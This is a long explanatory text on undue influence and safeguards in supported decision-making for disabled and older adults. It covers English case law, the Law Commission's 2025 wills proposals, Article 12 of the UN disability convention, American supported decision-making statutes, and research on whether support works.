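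Judges apply the test more or less strictly depending on what is at stake. A man known as Mr U had agreed that his wife could use his frozen sperm if he died. His fertility clinic had ethical concerns and asked him to withdraw his consent. He did, and died suddenly soon afterwards. His widow argued that the clinic had unduly influenced him. The Court of Appeal rejected her argument, largely because consent is so important in fertility law. Judges may be more willing to intervene when a decision would end someone's life.

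Craigie thinks the overborne will model could fit supported decisions, but has two reservations. A judge who has to consider the person's mental state may treat a diagnosis as proof that her will is weak. The model also allows supporters a lot of influence, since influence is not undue if the person ends up agreeing. This seems especially worrying when she relies on her supporter to explain the options, because someone who controls the explanation can convince her without much pressure.

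### When a court presumes undue influence

Pressure within a family usually has no witnesses, so English courts allow a person challenging a gift or contract to rely on an inference from the circumstances instead of proving the pressure directly. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (House of Lords, 2001), which concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts.

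The claimant must first show a relationship in which one person had influence over the other. Judges look for trust and confidence, reliance, dependence or vulnerability, or control by one over the other. Some relationships meet this condition automatically, including those of parent and child, doctor and patient, and spiritual adviser and devotee. Lawyers call this the presumption of influence. It does not imply wrongdoing, since doctors, for example, do influence their patients.

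She must then show that the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship, family feeling or charity don't easily account for it. Suppose Ruth inherited 40,000 dollars from her mother and English law applied to her. A court would want an explanation if she gave Helen 30,000 dollars, but not if she bought her a fifty-dollar scarf.

Once the challenger has shown both things, Ruth no longer has to prove that Helen pressed her. The burden of proof shifts to Helen, who has to show that she didn't abuse her position, usually by showing that Ruth had independent legal advice. If Helen can't, the court sets the gift aside.

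Support relationships meet the first condition almost by definition, as Craigie points out. A person who picks a supporter has to trust her, depends on her for at least part of the decision, and is likely to go along with what she proposes. Presuming influence doesn't imply that supporters are abusive, and it needn't single out disabled people, because the law presumes the same about any patient and her doctor. A legislature could add supporters to the list of relationships in which influence is presumed automatically.

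The outcome would then depend on which decisions call for an explanation. In *Etridge* the judges said that undue influence need not leave anyone worse off, but that it probably would in cases where it is presumed. Some later judgments seem to require an unfair or harmful result, and the legal scholar Mindy Chen-Wishart, who analysed the cases, thinks unfairness is the essence of the doctrine.

This suits commercial disputes, where a bad bargain for one side often means the other has taken advantage, but it suits support much less well. If Helen wears Ruth down until she stays in the spare room and saves her money, no judge will ask why Ruth lives cheaply with her sister. If Ruth freely decides to spend her inheritance on a year abroad with a friend who is also her supporter, the friend may have to justify the trip in court. So the model would do little about paternalistic pressure and would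 make risky decisions easier to overturn. Craigie still considers it a possible fit, but says that anyone who wants to avoid these results needs a different account of what calls for an explanation.

A sudden break with the person's own history might be a sign of undue influence. T's refusal of blood looked suspicious partly because it came suddenly after a private conversation, and a judge can notice that without deciding whether the refusal was wise. But a person who has just begun to make her own decisions may change her mind abruptly for good reasons.

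Lawyers also disagree about whether undue influence has to involve wrongdoing. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that it can be innocent, because it depends on whether the person's consent was impaired. Their critics reply that it is a fiction, and rather insulting, to say that someone who acted knowingly gave no real consent. Innocent cases matter a great deal in supported decision-making, where a mother might press her daughter to agree to sterilisation, or to give up a boyfriend, entirely out of love.

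### The 2025 proposal on wills

English courts do not allow this inference for wills. Whoever challenges a will has to prove coercion, usually from circumstantial evidence and after the main witness, the person who made the will, has died. According to the summary of *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales, judges are then likely to conclude that the persuasion was legitimate.

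The Law Commission recommended that judges should be able to infer undue influence where the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. They would have to consider the suspected person's conduct in relation to the making of the will, any relationship of influence between the two people, and the circumstances in which the will was made. The person defending the will would then have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that there was no undue influence. In practice, the person under suspicion, who is best able to describe what happened, would have to explain it.

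Clause 15 of the draft bill in the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law Volume II* (2025) keeps the definition from *Hall v Hall* almost word for word. The change would therefore affect who has to give an explanation, but not what undue influence means. The bill is also looser than the rule for gifts. A relationship of influence is one factor for the judge to consider and doesn't automatically trigger a presumption. The judge "may" make the finding but doesn't have to.

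An honest carer may have no way to prove, years later, that she never pressured a man who has since died. The obvious precaution for supporters is to make sure the person they support sees a solicitor alone and that the solicitor keeps notes.

The Law Commission also wants judges to keep undue influence separate from the question of whether a person understood her will. People had been challenging wills for lack of understanding when their real complaint was that the person understood the will but the wishes in it weren't hers. Supporters can also confuse the two. Dan can check that Ruth understands every clause of a document and still not know whether she wants to sign it.

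These are only recommendations. *Modernising wills*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the Government welcomed the review but wanted to consider carefully whether reform might compromise existing freedoms or the protection of elderly people. The Government was due to respond in full within a year.

### Pressure as incapacity or vulnerability

The two models in this part come from cases about living people whom a local authority wanted to protect. Craigie rejects both.

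*Re A* (2010) concerned a married woman of 29 with a learning disability who had stopped taking contraception. The judge accepted that Mrs A understood what she needed to know about contraception. But he found that her husband had put her under such pressure that she could not weigh the arguments for and against it, and that her decision was not "the product of her own free will". He concluded that she lacked mental capacity to decide, which treats an overborne will as a form of mental incapacity.

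The husband applied the pressure, but the court found that his wife lacked capacity, and this describes a problem between two people as a defect in one of them. The finding also gives the court power to decide in her best interests, although in this case the judge put that off until professionals had tried to work with the couple. Because the Mental Capacity Act requires an impairment of the mind or brain, a woman without a disability whose husband bullied her in the same way could not receive this finding.

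The remaining court-made model applies to people who have mental capacity under the Act. Judges use the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, an old power to protect adults when no statute does, for people whom they describe as vulnerable. *Re L* (2012) concerned an elderly couple whose son had reportedly threatened and controlled them. The Court of Appeal held that the power covers a vulnerable adult whose will someone else has overborne through improper influence. An earlier judge whom the court cited had warned that very little pressure may be enough when it draws on affection, duty or religious belief.

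*Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019) concerned a vulnerable adult, a blind man of 97 who wanted to live at home with his son. Mr Meyers had become malnourished in his son's care, in a house without basic amenities, and had needed hospital treatment. A social worker told the court that he could state his wishes autonomously. Hayden J found no evidence that the son had forced him to do anything, but thought their relationship was so intense that Mr Meyers could not make an informed decision. He called the influence "malign in its effect if not its intention". He let Mr Meyers go home but barred the son from living there.

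Lucy Series, a legal scholar, has suggested that this approach may suit support. Craigie doesn't see what the word "vulnerable" adds. The ordinary overborne will test already lets a judge consider someone's health and relationships, and "vulnerable" invites the assumption that a disabled person is easily led. Michael Dunn and colleagues have objected that most people with mental ill health or a disability should not automatically be considered at higher risk of undue influence.

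### Keeping the discussion open

Craigie's own model starts from official guidance on the Mental Capacity Act, which tells people not to use "undue pressure" when helping someone decide. The guidance says this might include simply "seeking to influence the person's decision", which, taken literally, would rule out most support. To make the guidance usable, she draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as discursive control, which concerns whether a person can still think a choice through and discuss it with others.

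On her test, a supporter exerts undue influence by limiting the person's ability to respond to features the options had before the supporter got involved, such as the rent and the distance to work, or by limiting the discussion the two of them can have about those features. A supporter may point out consequences and say how likely they are, ask how they fit with what the person cares about, and help the person build skills. A supporter may not add other considerations, such as a threat, a reward or emotional leverage, or push in ways that close the discussion down, as even an uninvited "If I were you" might.

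The test explains what is wrong with Helen's sighing without requiring proof that Helen meant harm, that Ruth lost out or that Ruth's mind is weak. It also gives supporters advice they can follow. Craigie acknowledges the danger that courts might use it to cancel supported decisions too readily, since few families could get through a major decision without an uninvited opinion. The test is the last of her three possible fits.

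It can also be hard to tell a feature of the options from something the supporter has added. Helen may really be lonely if Ruth leaves, and Ruth might want to know that. Helen gives Ruth a fact about the choice if she says so once and helps her think about it, but she is using her loneliness as leverage if she says so every night in tears. A judge who knew only that Helen had mentioned her loneliness couldn't tell which she had done.

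### The tattoos

The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland, a public body, describes a young woman with a mild learning disability who befriends a group who are into tattoos. They urge her to get one, and a tattoo artist connected to the group persuades her to have several large ones. She will struggle to pay her bills, and there is a concern that the group told her she could stay with them only if she went ahead. None of these people is her supporter, but the case shows how the three models Craigie keeps can lead to different conclusions from the same facts.

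A judge applying the overborne will test would need to know whether the young woman came to want the tattoos, which the case study leaves out. If she did, the group led her, but if she agreed only to keep her friends, she was saying yes "to satisfy someone else", in Lord Donaldson's phrase, and the group drove her. Her family would have to prove that it drove her, probably from what she said to people outside the group before and after.

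The inference model does not presume that new friends have influence over her, so she would first have to show that she had come to depend on them. Buying several large tattoos that leave her unable to pay her bills would then probably call for an explanation, and the other side would have to show that she chose freely. Because the tattoo artist has the money, a court would also have to decide how far the artist shared in the friends' influence or knew about it.

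A judge applying discursive control would look at the ultimatum. The group made losing her friends a consequence of refusing the tattoo, and it is difficult to discuss a design openly with people who will drop you if you say no.

The models come apart once some of the facts change. The table assumes that she did depend on the group.

| Version of the case | Overborne will | Inference | Discursive control |
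|---|---|---|---|
| The group gives the ultimatum; she dislikes tattoos and can't afford them | Undue | Presumed undue | Undue |
| The group gives the ultimatum; she comes to love the tattoos but can't afford them | Not undue | Presumed undue | Undue |
| The group gives the ultimatum; she dislikes tattoos, but the artist works for nothing | Undue | Less likely to be presumed undue | Undue |
| Nobody gives an ultimatum; her friends' enthusiasm wins her over, and she can't afford them | Not undue | Possibly presumed undue | Not undue |

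The last version is probably the most common, and only the inference model casts doubt on the decision. Many young people without disabilities spend too much on tattoos because their friends have them. In the second version she is happy with the result, and it seems wrong to cancel her decision on her behalf, even though the group treated her badly.

That suggests using different tests for different purposes. Discursive control seems a good standard for how supporters should behave, and a supporter who gives ultimatums should not keep the job. Cancelling the person's decision against her wishes should require more than that. Ryan Morgan and James Devenney have criticised a similar gap between standards in medicine, where professional guidance forbids doctors to put any pressure on patients but the law of undue influence tolerates a good deal. For supported decisions the gap may be useful,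 because under a single strict test the supported person would lose her decision through her supporter's mistakes.

The Commission's remedy is gentler than a court order. Someone checks whether the young woman has heard about all the options and their drawbacks, and whether she has had a suitable place and enough time to think. This is worth doing before she gets the tattoos, since a court can't remove them. But as Craigie notes, this remedy doesn't include help with relationships or confidence. If the young woman is afraid of losing her only friends, she may gain more from meeting other people than from hearing about the price of tattoos.

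### "We are one opinion"

All these tests are easiest to apply when the person had a view of her own before anyone tried to influence her. In *London Borough of Brent v NB*, a 2017 London case, it was doubtful whether MB had such a view. He was 22, with cerebral palsy, a learning disability and a brain injury, and his mother was closely involved in his care. He had the chance to stay in residential rehabilitation, but his mother was strongly against it, and so was he. The judge found that the mother's remark "we are one opinion" best summed up their relationship.

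A psychologist told the court that MB found it hard to imagine being separate from his mother and so could not weigh a decision that involved leaving her. The judge postponed the case so that the family could have therapy, but four sessions made no notable difference, and the therapist said that nobody could change such a relationship in a few weeks. The judge then found that MB was "unable or unwilling" to express views that differed from his mother's. She held that his brain injury and learning disability left him without the mental capacity to decide about the placement, so she did not have to rule on whether his mother's influence could have the same effect. She still accepted that his wish not to go was his own and gave it legal weight, as Craigie reports.

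None of the three models works well here. It is hard to say that MB's mother overpowered his will if he formed it by agreeing with her. She fits the presumption of influence exactly, but a young man's preference for home over an institution hardly needs explaining. Discursive control comes closest, because the two of them probably could not discuss living apart as a real possibility, but the test doesn't show what to do about that. Asking whether the outcome would have been different if he had wanted something else doesn't help much either, if he had never been in a position to want anything else.

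The judge still seems right to have accepted MB's wish. Most people get their deepest attachments from their parents, and nobody disregards those attachments for that reason. The better criticism is that the help came so late. A few weekends away when MB was 17, like those Ruth tried before choosing a flat, might have given him something to compare with home.

### How English judges have treated influence

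*Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity* (Ariyo, Kane and colleagues, 2023) examines how often and in what terms English judges connect influence with mental capacity. The researchers searched published judgments up to November 2019, most of them from the Court of Protection, which decides cases under the Mental Capacity Act. From 152 judgments they kept the 20 in which the court discussed a named person's influence on someone's decision-making and then ruled on capacity. In half of these cases, the person whose capacity was in question had an intellectual disability. The researchers sorted the 54 relevant statements in the judgments into types, some of which overlap.

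The largest group, 15 statements from eight cases, described someone who could not maintain an independent view around the influencer. Twelve described a relationship that narrowed the person's outlook, as with a young man with epilepsy who could not picture a future apart from his mother. Another twelve concerned the value the person placed on the relationship. Six described general suggestibility. In one of these, a psychiatrist believed he could have persuaded a woman to hand over everything she owned in return for help in meeting a celebrity. The last six described people who would not accept facts about the influencer, such as a partner's convictions for sexual offences.

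When judges tied influence to part of the legal test, they usually chose the ability to "use or weigh" information, as in *Re A*. In at least fourteen of the twenty cases, judges found that the person lacked capacity for one or more of the decisions.

The statements about valued relationships are the most troubling, because judges drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. A man with a brain injury said it was normal for him to give weight to what his wife wanted. The judge agreed that close relatives naturally influence each other and did not intervene. An 82-year-old woman with dementia was equally loyal to her family, but her daughter and grandson were suspected of abusing her. A psychiatrist persuaded the court that her "overwhelming sense of loyalty" distorted her thinking and that she lacked capacity. The suspicion of abuse probably explains the difference and is a good reason to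 protect her, but the court recorded a concern about her relatives' conduct as a fact about her mind. Ariyo and colleagues think the Court of Protection still has to show how it tells such cases apart.

Since a Court of Appeal decision in 2013, judges have had to find that an impairment causes a person's inability to decide before they can use the Mental Capacity Act. Ariyo and colleagues call *Re A* legally incoherent because the judge never said whether the woman's disability or her husband caused her inability to decide. The two causes can be hard to separate. The carers of G, a 94-year-old woman, were suspected of exploiting her and of making her believe that she would end up in a care home without them. A social worker blamed the carers for her inability to decide, while a psychiatrist attributed it mainly to her dementia. The judge preferred the psychiatrist's view, so the Act applied.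 If she had preferred the social worker's, only the High Court's inherent jurisdiction would have been available, and no statute sets its limits. In another case, a woman had a disability and was also being coerced, and the judge said, "Both exist together". Singapore's Court of Appeal, applying a nearly identical statute, has allowed judges to rely on both causes.

Ariyo and colleagues argue that a capacity assessment should continue for as long as it takes to investigate a possible influence and, where appropriate, reduce it. The assessor might see the person alone on several days, somewhere not controlled by whoever may be influencing them. If the decision can't wait, the assessor should treat the result as provisional and revisit it.

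The sample is small, and judges choose which judgments to publish, so these figures can't show how often undue influence occurs. The sample also excludes cases in which influence was only helpful. The influencers in these judgments were relatives, partners and carers. No court treated a doctor or a social worker as the problem, but professionals bring most of the cases, and a person who thinks her social worker is pressuring her has no easy way to bring her complaint before a judge.

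## Guarding against conflicts of interest and abuse

Judges usually hear about undue influence late, after a gift has gone through or a patient has refused a blood transfusion. Article 12(4) obliges states to act earlier, by building safeguards against abuse into every arrangement that affects how someone exercises legal capacity. In her report to the UN Human Rights Council, Devandas Aguilar adds that these safeguards must protect people while they receive support, without stopping them from making decisions, taking risks or making mistakes. By that standard, a rule could keep Helen from moving Ruth's inheritance into Helen's own account, but it couldn't let an official stop Ruth from spending the money on a year abroad.

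### The requirements of Article 12(4)

The paragraph sets six requirements for these arrangements and a seventh for the safeguards themselves.

An arrangement must respect the person's rights, will and preferences. Whitlatch and Diller (2022), two American lawyers who favour supported decision-making, explain in *Supported Decision-Making: Potential and Challenges for Older Persons* that Wisconsin's statute does this by barring supporters from signing legal documents for the person or binding the person to an agreement. Under a rule like this, Helen could argue against the flat but couldn't cancel the lease. The rule wouldn't help much if Helen falsely told the letting agent that Ruth had changed her mind and he believed it. For such cases, Devandas Aguilar wants people to have some way to challenge a supporter who isn't following the person's wishes.

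Supported decision-making must be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. A supporter has a conflict of interest when she stands to gain from one of the options, whether or not this affects what she does. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn 2021), a critical study of the American statutes, reports that the supporter promises in Texas's standard form to act loyally and without self-interest. According to *Model Language for Supported Decision-Making Statutes*, four other states, including Alaska and Delaware, require the person to enter the agreement voluntarily and without undue influence. This requirement covers the signing but not the decisions that follow. The Texas wording, read strictly, would exclude most relatives, since anyone who lives with the person or expects to inherit from her has something to gain. It seems more workable for the supporter to declare her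 interest and let someone else help with that decision.

Proportionality means that a measure should restrict a person no more than the problem requires. For example, under an American model law on guardianship enacted in Washington and Maine, a court may appoint a guardian only if the person can't meet essential needs even with services, technology or supported decision-making. Kohn compares this to letting drivers wear their glasses for the eyesight test.

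*Supported Decision-Making—Its Success Demands Guardianship Reform* (Bailly, 2025) describes two New York guardianship laws, only one of which meets the tailoring requirement. Under the general law, a judge must fit the guardian's powers to the things the person can't do. The other, mainly for people with developmental disabilities, offers only plenary guardianship, and the court need not hold a hearing when the parents apply. So a stroke patient might lose control only of his investments, while an eighteen-year-old woman with Down syndrome would lose the right to make nearly all her own decisions, even if she manages her daily life better than he does.

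The arrangement must also apply for the shortest time possible. Colombia, for example, caps support agreements at five years. In Ireland, a court that finds someone unable to decide must normally reconsider within a year, or within three if she is unlikely to regain the ability. American support agreements generally last until somebody revokes them. A time limit is odd for help that someone has chosen and likes, and Ruth may want Helen's for life. The limit makes more sense as a date for asking her whether she still wants the help. Because "the shortest time possible" suits imposed measures better than chosen ones, some governments, including Australia in its declaration on the treaty, take the paragraph to permit guardianship under safeguards.

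Finally, a court or a competent, independent and impartial authority must review the arrangement regularly. Spanish judges must normally review the support measures they order at least every three years. For Damaso, the man who hoarded rubbish, the Tribunal Supremo required a review every six months.

The seventh requirement is that safeguards be proportional to how far the arrangement affects the person's rights and interests. A sister who explains the electricity bill needs hardly any oversight, while a curator who can send cleaners into a man's home against his will needs oversight by a judge. Much of the argument about oversight concerns where a signed support agreement falls between these two cases.

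### Choosing a supporter

Suppose Ruth wants a written agreement under which Helen helps her manage the $40,000 she inherited. The safeguards below are listed roughly in the order they would come up, though no single country uses all of them.

Some laws bar certain people from acting as supporters. The District of Columbia excludes anyone whom a government agency has found to have abused, neglected or exploited the person, and anyone with certain criminal convictions. Alaska excludes people who provide services to the person. Ireland has a similar list and generally also excludes the owners and staff of a home where the person lives, unless they are close relatives.

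These rules take little effort to apply and are probably worth having, but they exclude only people with a record or an obviously conflicting role. Helen would pass them all even though she could gain from the money, while Dan, who has nothing to gain from it, might fail because he works for a disability service. Excluding staff is also hard on someone who has spent twenty years in an institution, where a care worker may be the only person who understands her speech. In that case, it might be better to let the worker interpret and have someone else help with the money.

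New York added a check at the signing stage in 2022. A facilitator authorised by the state's developmental disabilities agency works with the person and her supporters and reviews the agreement. Banks and others who accept her decisions mostly want protection from liability, and New York gives it only for agreements made under the agency's auspices, so that it depends on an independent review. A facilitator who talked to Ruth without Helen in the room might learn that the agreement was Helen's idea.

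### Watching the arrangement

In British Columbia, an adult who gives a representative authority over her routine finances must in certain circumstances also name a monitor, who checks that the representative is doing the job properly. The monitor may visit the adult and talk to her, and can take concerns to the province's Public Guardian and Trustee. If Ruth had a monitor, he could ask her in March what had happened to the 40,000 dollars, while there was still time to get it back. But the adult need not name a monitor when the representative is her husband. This exemption is generous, given that the wives in *Etridge* had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts.

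Ireland relies instead on a public body, the Decision Support Service, which keeps the register of co-decision-making agreements and receives a yearly report from each co-decision-maker. These reports are better at catching honest mistakes than theft, because a dishonest co-decision-maker can leave things out, so someone has to compare them with bank statements or talk to the person. A register can also show whether an agreement is still in force. Kohn points out that in the United States a supporter acting in bad faith can keep showing people a copy of the agreement after the person has ended it. A bank could detect this if it could look up the agreement in a register.

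Some American states rely on outsiders to report abuse. In Texas, anyone who has received a copy of a supported decision-making agreement, or knows of one, must tell the authorities if they suspect the supporter of abuse, neglect or exploitation. In Indiana and Rhode Island, the duty applies whoever the suspected abuser is.

### Ending the arrangement, complaining and going to court

A supported person's simplest protection is her power to dismiss the supporter. Devandas Aguilar found that people can generally end private support agreements at any time, but several American states have made this harder. In Alaska the person must end the agreement in front of two witnesses or a notary, and must notify the supporter in person, by certified mail or electronically. Indiana, Louisiana and Rhode Island require her to end it in writing. Someone who needs help with letters would need help ending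 the agreement, possibly from the supporter she wants to dismiss. In a favourable review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Tom Simmons lists among the proposals in Kohn's article a form that lets the person revoke the agreement at will.

Even a simple complaints procedure may be of little use to someone who depends on her supporter for lifts, meals or a bedroom, so it matters who else can complain. In Ireland anyone may complain about a decision-making assistant, including Dan or a neighbour. The Decision Support Service can investigate and take a well-founded complaint to court, and the court can end the assistant's role. A small number of complaints would be hard to interpret. Kohn cites research from other settings in which people with cognitive disabilities underreported abuse even when they had somebody to tell.

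Courts are the last check, but they can end up restricting the person who was abused instead of the abuser. In Delaware, a judge can limit or end an agreement after finding that the person can't make the decisions it covers even with help. If a court heard that Helen had taken the money and responded by appointing a guardian for Ruth, Ruth would lose her rights because of what Helen did, much as the wife in *Re A* did because of her husband. The model law on guardianship makes this less likely. Whoever asks for a guardian must name anyone who has regularly helped the person make decisions in the past six months. Those helpers get notice of the hearing, and the person may bring a supporter, so the judge can see how the support works before ruling that she can't manage.

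### Kohn's case against the American statutes

By March 2021, ten states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on supported decision-making agreements, and Bailly puts the 2025 total at at least fifteen states and the District. Kohn, a law professor at Syracuse University, reviewed the first eleven laws. She supports the practice but argues that the laws give rights mostly to supporters and outsiders, while the disabled person gains very little and loses some protection.

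People don't need a statute to ask friends for help with their decisions, and Kohn thinks a state that tried to forbid it would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech and association. They don't need a signed agreement to avoid guardianship either. Judges in New York refused to appoint guardians for people with good informal support years before the state had a statute. In most of the states Kohn studied, the only new right the supported person gained was that supporters must keep her information confidential. Texas went further and made the supporter a fiduciary, someone legally required to put another person's interests first.

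Outsiders such as banks and clinics gained more protection. Like Texas, the other states commonly shield them from liability for relying on an agreement in good faith. Nevada's immunity extends to anyone who in good faith follows "the direction of a supporter" named in an agreement. Immunity may well help get a disabled person's decisions recognised, as defenders of these laws say, but it protects the bank against claims by its own customer. If Ruth's supporter, Helen, told the bank that Ruth wanted 10,000 dollars transferred, and Ruth had said no such thing, Ruth might have no claim against the bank for believing Helen.

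The laws also affect how willing outsiders are to ask questions. Texas requires them to rely on an agreement without exception, so a clerk who vaguely suspects abuse takes a legal risk by refusing the agreement and almost none by accepting it. North Dakota and the District of Columbia drop the requirement when there is good reason to suspect abuse or believe the person needs protective services. Those exceptions seem clearly right, and other states would probably lose little by adopting them.

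In Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, supporters also gained the power to enforce a person's decision without that person's involvement or consent. Kohn imagines a man who quarrels with a friend and says he doesn't want to see him again. His supporter, who never liked the friend, blocks the friend's number and forbids him to visit. Most people make up after a quarrel, but this man may never learn that his friend tried to ring. In a second version, the supporter keeps criticising the friend until the man gives in on a bad day, then never mentions the subject again. A supporter could do much of this without any statute, but the statute gives her legal backing if the friend objects.

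Supported decision-making laws often limit supporters' liability. In North Dakota, supporters who act in good faith are liable to the person they support only for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Kohn compares supported decision-making agreements with durable powers of attorney, which are notorious as a "license to steal" because of abuse. Powers of attorney at least come with a fiduciary duty. She also worries about what the laws signal. A woman with an intellectual disability told Kohn that she feared doctors would listen to her less and expect her to bring a supporter if her state passed such a law.

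Kohn thinks these laws spread despite being lopsided because they suited several groups at once. Relatives got legal standing and avoided the expense of guardianship proceedings. Disability advocates got a law in the language of the UN treaty, and conservatives got one that cost little and kept officials out of family life. The states also had British Columbia's act as a model, but they left out its monitor. Whitlatch and Diller found that no American statute had one as of March 2022.

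She works out from the statutes what a bad supporter could do, but she doesn't report any cases in which one did. Two of her general claims are also too strong. She writes that the laws put no meaningful limits on who may be a supporter, but the District of Columbia's exclusions look fairly meaningful. She writes that no capacity requirement applies to signing, but four of the states require the person to understand the nature and effect of the agreement. She is right to object when advocates compare guardianship as it is practised with support as it ought to be. But she compares the support statutes with the safeguards in reformed guardianship law, even though she acknowledges that guardianship in practice falls well short of that law.

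### What defenders of the laws reply

Whitlatch and Diller take the fear of abuse seriously but see no evidence that support agreements put older people at greater risk of it than other arrangements do. An independent evaluation of an early American pilot, the Nonotuck project, concluded that participants had not suffered abuse, neglect or financial exploitation because of supported decision-making. Experts at a meeting convened by the American Bar Association agreed that every arrangement carries some risk, including support agreements, joint bank accounts and guardianships.

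This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks guardianship is the safe choice, but little evidence supports it, and Whitlatch and Diller say they know of no American study of the question. In one large survey they cite, 4.7 per cent of older people reported financial exploitation. At that rate, a group of twenty would include about one victim, so finding none in a small pilot can't show that support is safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. The pilot was also in Massachusetts, where the agreements had no legal force, so it provides little evidence about the powers and immunities that Kohn objects to.

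They also reply that a supporter has less power than an agent under a power of attorney, who can act without the person's knowledge. This is a good answer in Wisconsin but a weaker one in the three states where supporters can enforce decisions alone.

The best-supported reply is about outsiders who refuse to deal with disabled people at all. Whitlatch and Diller describe Dolores, a former government translator in Washington who fell behind on her rent. Her landlord would accept a payment plan only if a court appointed a guardian or conservator, and she agreed in order to keep her home. She lost control of her money, her health care and her daily affairs. In October 2018 she became the first older adult in the District to have her guardianship ended in favour of supported decision-making. Landlords, hospitals and banks make such demands partly because they fear being sued later for dealing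 with a person who lacked mental capacity. Immunity removes that fear, and without it the protection that Kohn wants to preserve might do little for someone who can't rent a flat.

Kohn proposes instead that states promote agreements with no legal status, and provide model forms and training for supporters. States would also forbid guardianship wherever support would be enough, make it easier for people to share their records with a supporter, and pay for supporters for people who have nobody. She argues that people can already use an unofficial agreement to explain the supporter's role, and quotes a man who wrote that his gives him and his family "a paper to show other people that I can make my own decisions". She acknowledges that he was writing to ask legislators to give such agreements legal force.

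As a compromise, a state could drop unconditional immunity and the supporter's power to act alone, which create most of the danger, and still protect a bank that deals honestly with the customer herself. New York's use of facilitators partly achieves this. Kohn suggests that states that insist on giving agreements legal status could bar supporters from enforcing decisions, or let them do so only in the person's presence or with her explicit consent.

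### What oversight costs

Every safeguard described here has drawbacks, and they often fall on the supported person. Devandas Aguilar found that people who must go to court to have their support recognised face inaccessible proceedings, higher costs, delays, and judges who need intensive training. Private agreements avoid court, but many countries require a notary or a register, which can expose personal information. Outsiders may also come to think that nobody can decide anything without a registered agreement, which is close to what the woman who spoke to Kohn feared.

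Oversight also intrudes on the person's freedom. If a doctor or priest must report any suspicion of abuse, the person can't tell either of them about it in confidence. A monitor who asks Ruth why she spent 300 dollars on seedlings is asking a question that nobody asks Helen, who also buys plants. This objection is partly about equality, and it is a good one. It is weaker when the checks fall on the supporter, because a monitor can ask Helen for the receipts without asking Ruth for her reasons.

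Formality may also put people off. Many advocates have opposed fiduciary duties for supporters, arguing that volunteers would refuse to serve. This is plausible, since a neighbour who is happy to read someone's post may not want a lawyer's duties, but it is still a prediction. Texas, which imposed the duty after lobbying by a section of the State Bar, would be the obvious place to test it.

Monitors can be hard to find. British Columbia's model assumes that the person can find two people she trusts. According to a National Academies of Sciences report cited by Whitlatch and Diller, about a quarter of Americans over 65 who live in the community are socially isolated. Many of them would struggle to find even one such person. *A Real Bucket of Worms*, an Australian paper, proposes a professional facilitator to advise and oversee supporters, but somebody would have to pay for this, which is a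 problem for legislators who liked supported decision-making because it looked cheap.

Some safeguards work by giving people more help rather than by adding controls. Sweden's "personal ombudsmen" are independent advocates who seek out people with psychosocial disabilities, win their trust and support them in many areas of life. Devandas Aguilar cites research showing that the scheme benefits its clients and reduces the use and cost of specialised services. She also thinks that access to independent advice lowers the risk of undue influence. This seems plausible, because a person with two sources of help can compare them and still has support if they lose one.

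### Questions for an outsider

A doctor, a bank manager or a worried neighbour can learn a lot from the questions below. A bad answer is a reason to look more closely at the supporter, but not in itself a reason to take decisions away from the person.

- Can she say or show who helps her, and with what? Did she choose them?
- What does the supporter stand to gain from her decisions, and does she know about it?
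- Does anyone else regularly spend time with her alone?
- If the supporter handles her money, who else sees the statements?
- Does the help stay within the areas she asked for? When did somebody last ask whether she still wants it?
- Could she end the arrangement tomorrow without the supporter's help, and would she lose her home, her meals or her transport if she did?
- When did the supporter last help her do something the supporter disagreed with?
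- Who would hear a complaint, and could they remove the supporter without removing her rights?
- Is the amount of checking reasonable for the amount of power the supporter has?

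## Judging whether support works

An outsider who asks good questions can judge one arrangement, but governments and disability services also need to know whether support works in general. The answer depends on what they want support to achieve. Suppose that a year after moving into the older flat near Helen, Ruth is lonelier than she was in the spare room, has twice run out of money before the end of the month, and says she would make the same choice again. An evaluator who measures wellbeing might call her support a failure, while one who asks whether she got what she chose would call it a success.

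### What success could mean

Researchers could check at least five things: whether people's decisions match their wishes more closely, whether they become more confident and better at deciding, whether they become happier and healthier, whether fewer live under guardianship, and whether fewer suffer abuse. Article 12 requires respect for people's wishes and protection from abuse but not better wellbeing, so a support scheme could satisfy the treaty without making anyone happier or healthier. A government choosing between paying for supporters and paying for home care will still reasonably ask about wellbeing.

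Five studies come closest to measuring any of this. Four are independent evaluations of small pilots, two in South Australia and one each in Israel and Massachusetts. The fifth is a French randomised trial of a related kind of support. In the table, a dash means the study reported no result of that kind.

| Study | Match with wishes | Confidence and skills | Wellbeing | Guardianship or coercion | Abuse |
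|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2011–12 | – | Interviews | Interviews, mostly about relationships | Evaluator's judgement only | – |
| South Australia, 2014–15 | – | Interviews | Interviews | – | – |
| Israel, 2014–15 | – | Interviews before and after | – | Attempts to end guardianship | – |
| Massachusetts, to 2016 | Satisfaction with decisions | Interviews | Interviews | – | Interviews |
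| France, 2019–21 | – | Questionnaires | Questionnaires | Compulsory admissions | – |

The two columns with the fewest entries are the ones that matter most under Article 12. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for measuring whether decisions match the person's wishes, because someone who has never had much choice may be satisfied with very little.

### How little anyone knew in 2013

Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013) described *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?* as the first systematic attempt to test advocates' claims. They found "almost no evidence as to how decisions are actually made" in support relationships, no research on whether the decisions were good, and no data on how often supporters abused or pressured the people they were helping. They liked the idea of support but thought it might leave some people more exposed to manipulation than before.

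Most of what they did find came from British Columbia. Harrison, a master's student, had studied 93 people there who had signed the broader kind of representation agreement, which gives the representative more authority. More than 80 per cent spoke to their representative at least several times a week, and nearly half did so every day. Most had talked about their values and how these should affect treatment. These findings are encouraging, but Harrison did not describe how any particular decision was made, so the representatives could have been listening to people or telling them what to do. Her subjects also tended to be married, educated and fairly well off, and it isn't clear that any of them had an intellectual disability.

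Uptake was discouraging. In Saskatchewan, where courts could appoint either a guardian or a co-decision-maker, only 30 of 446 applications over about seven years were for a co-decision-maker.

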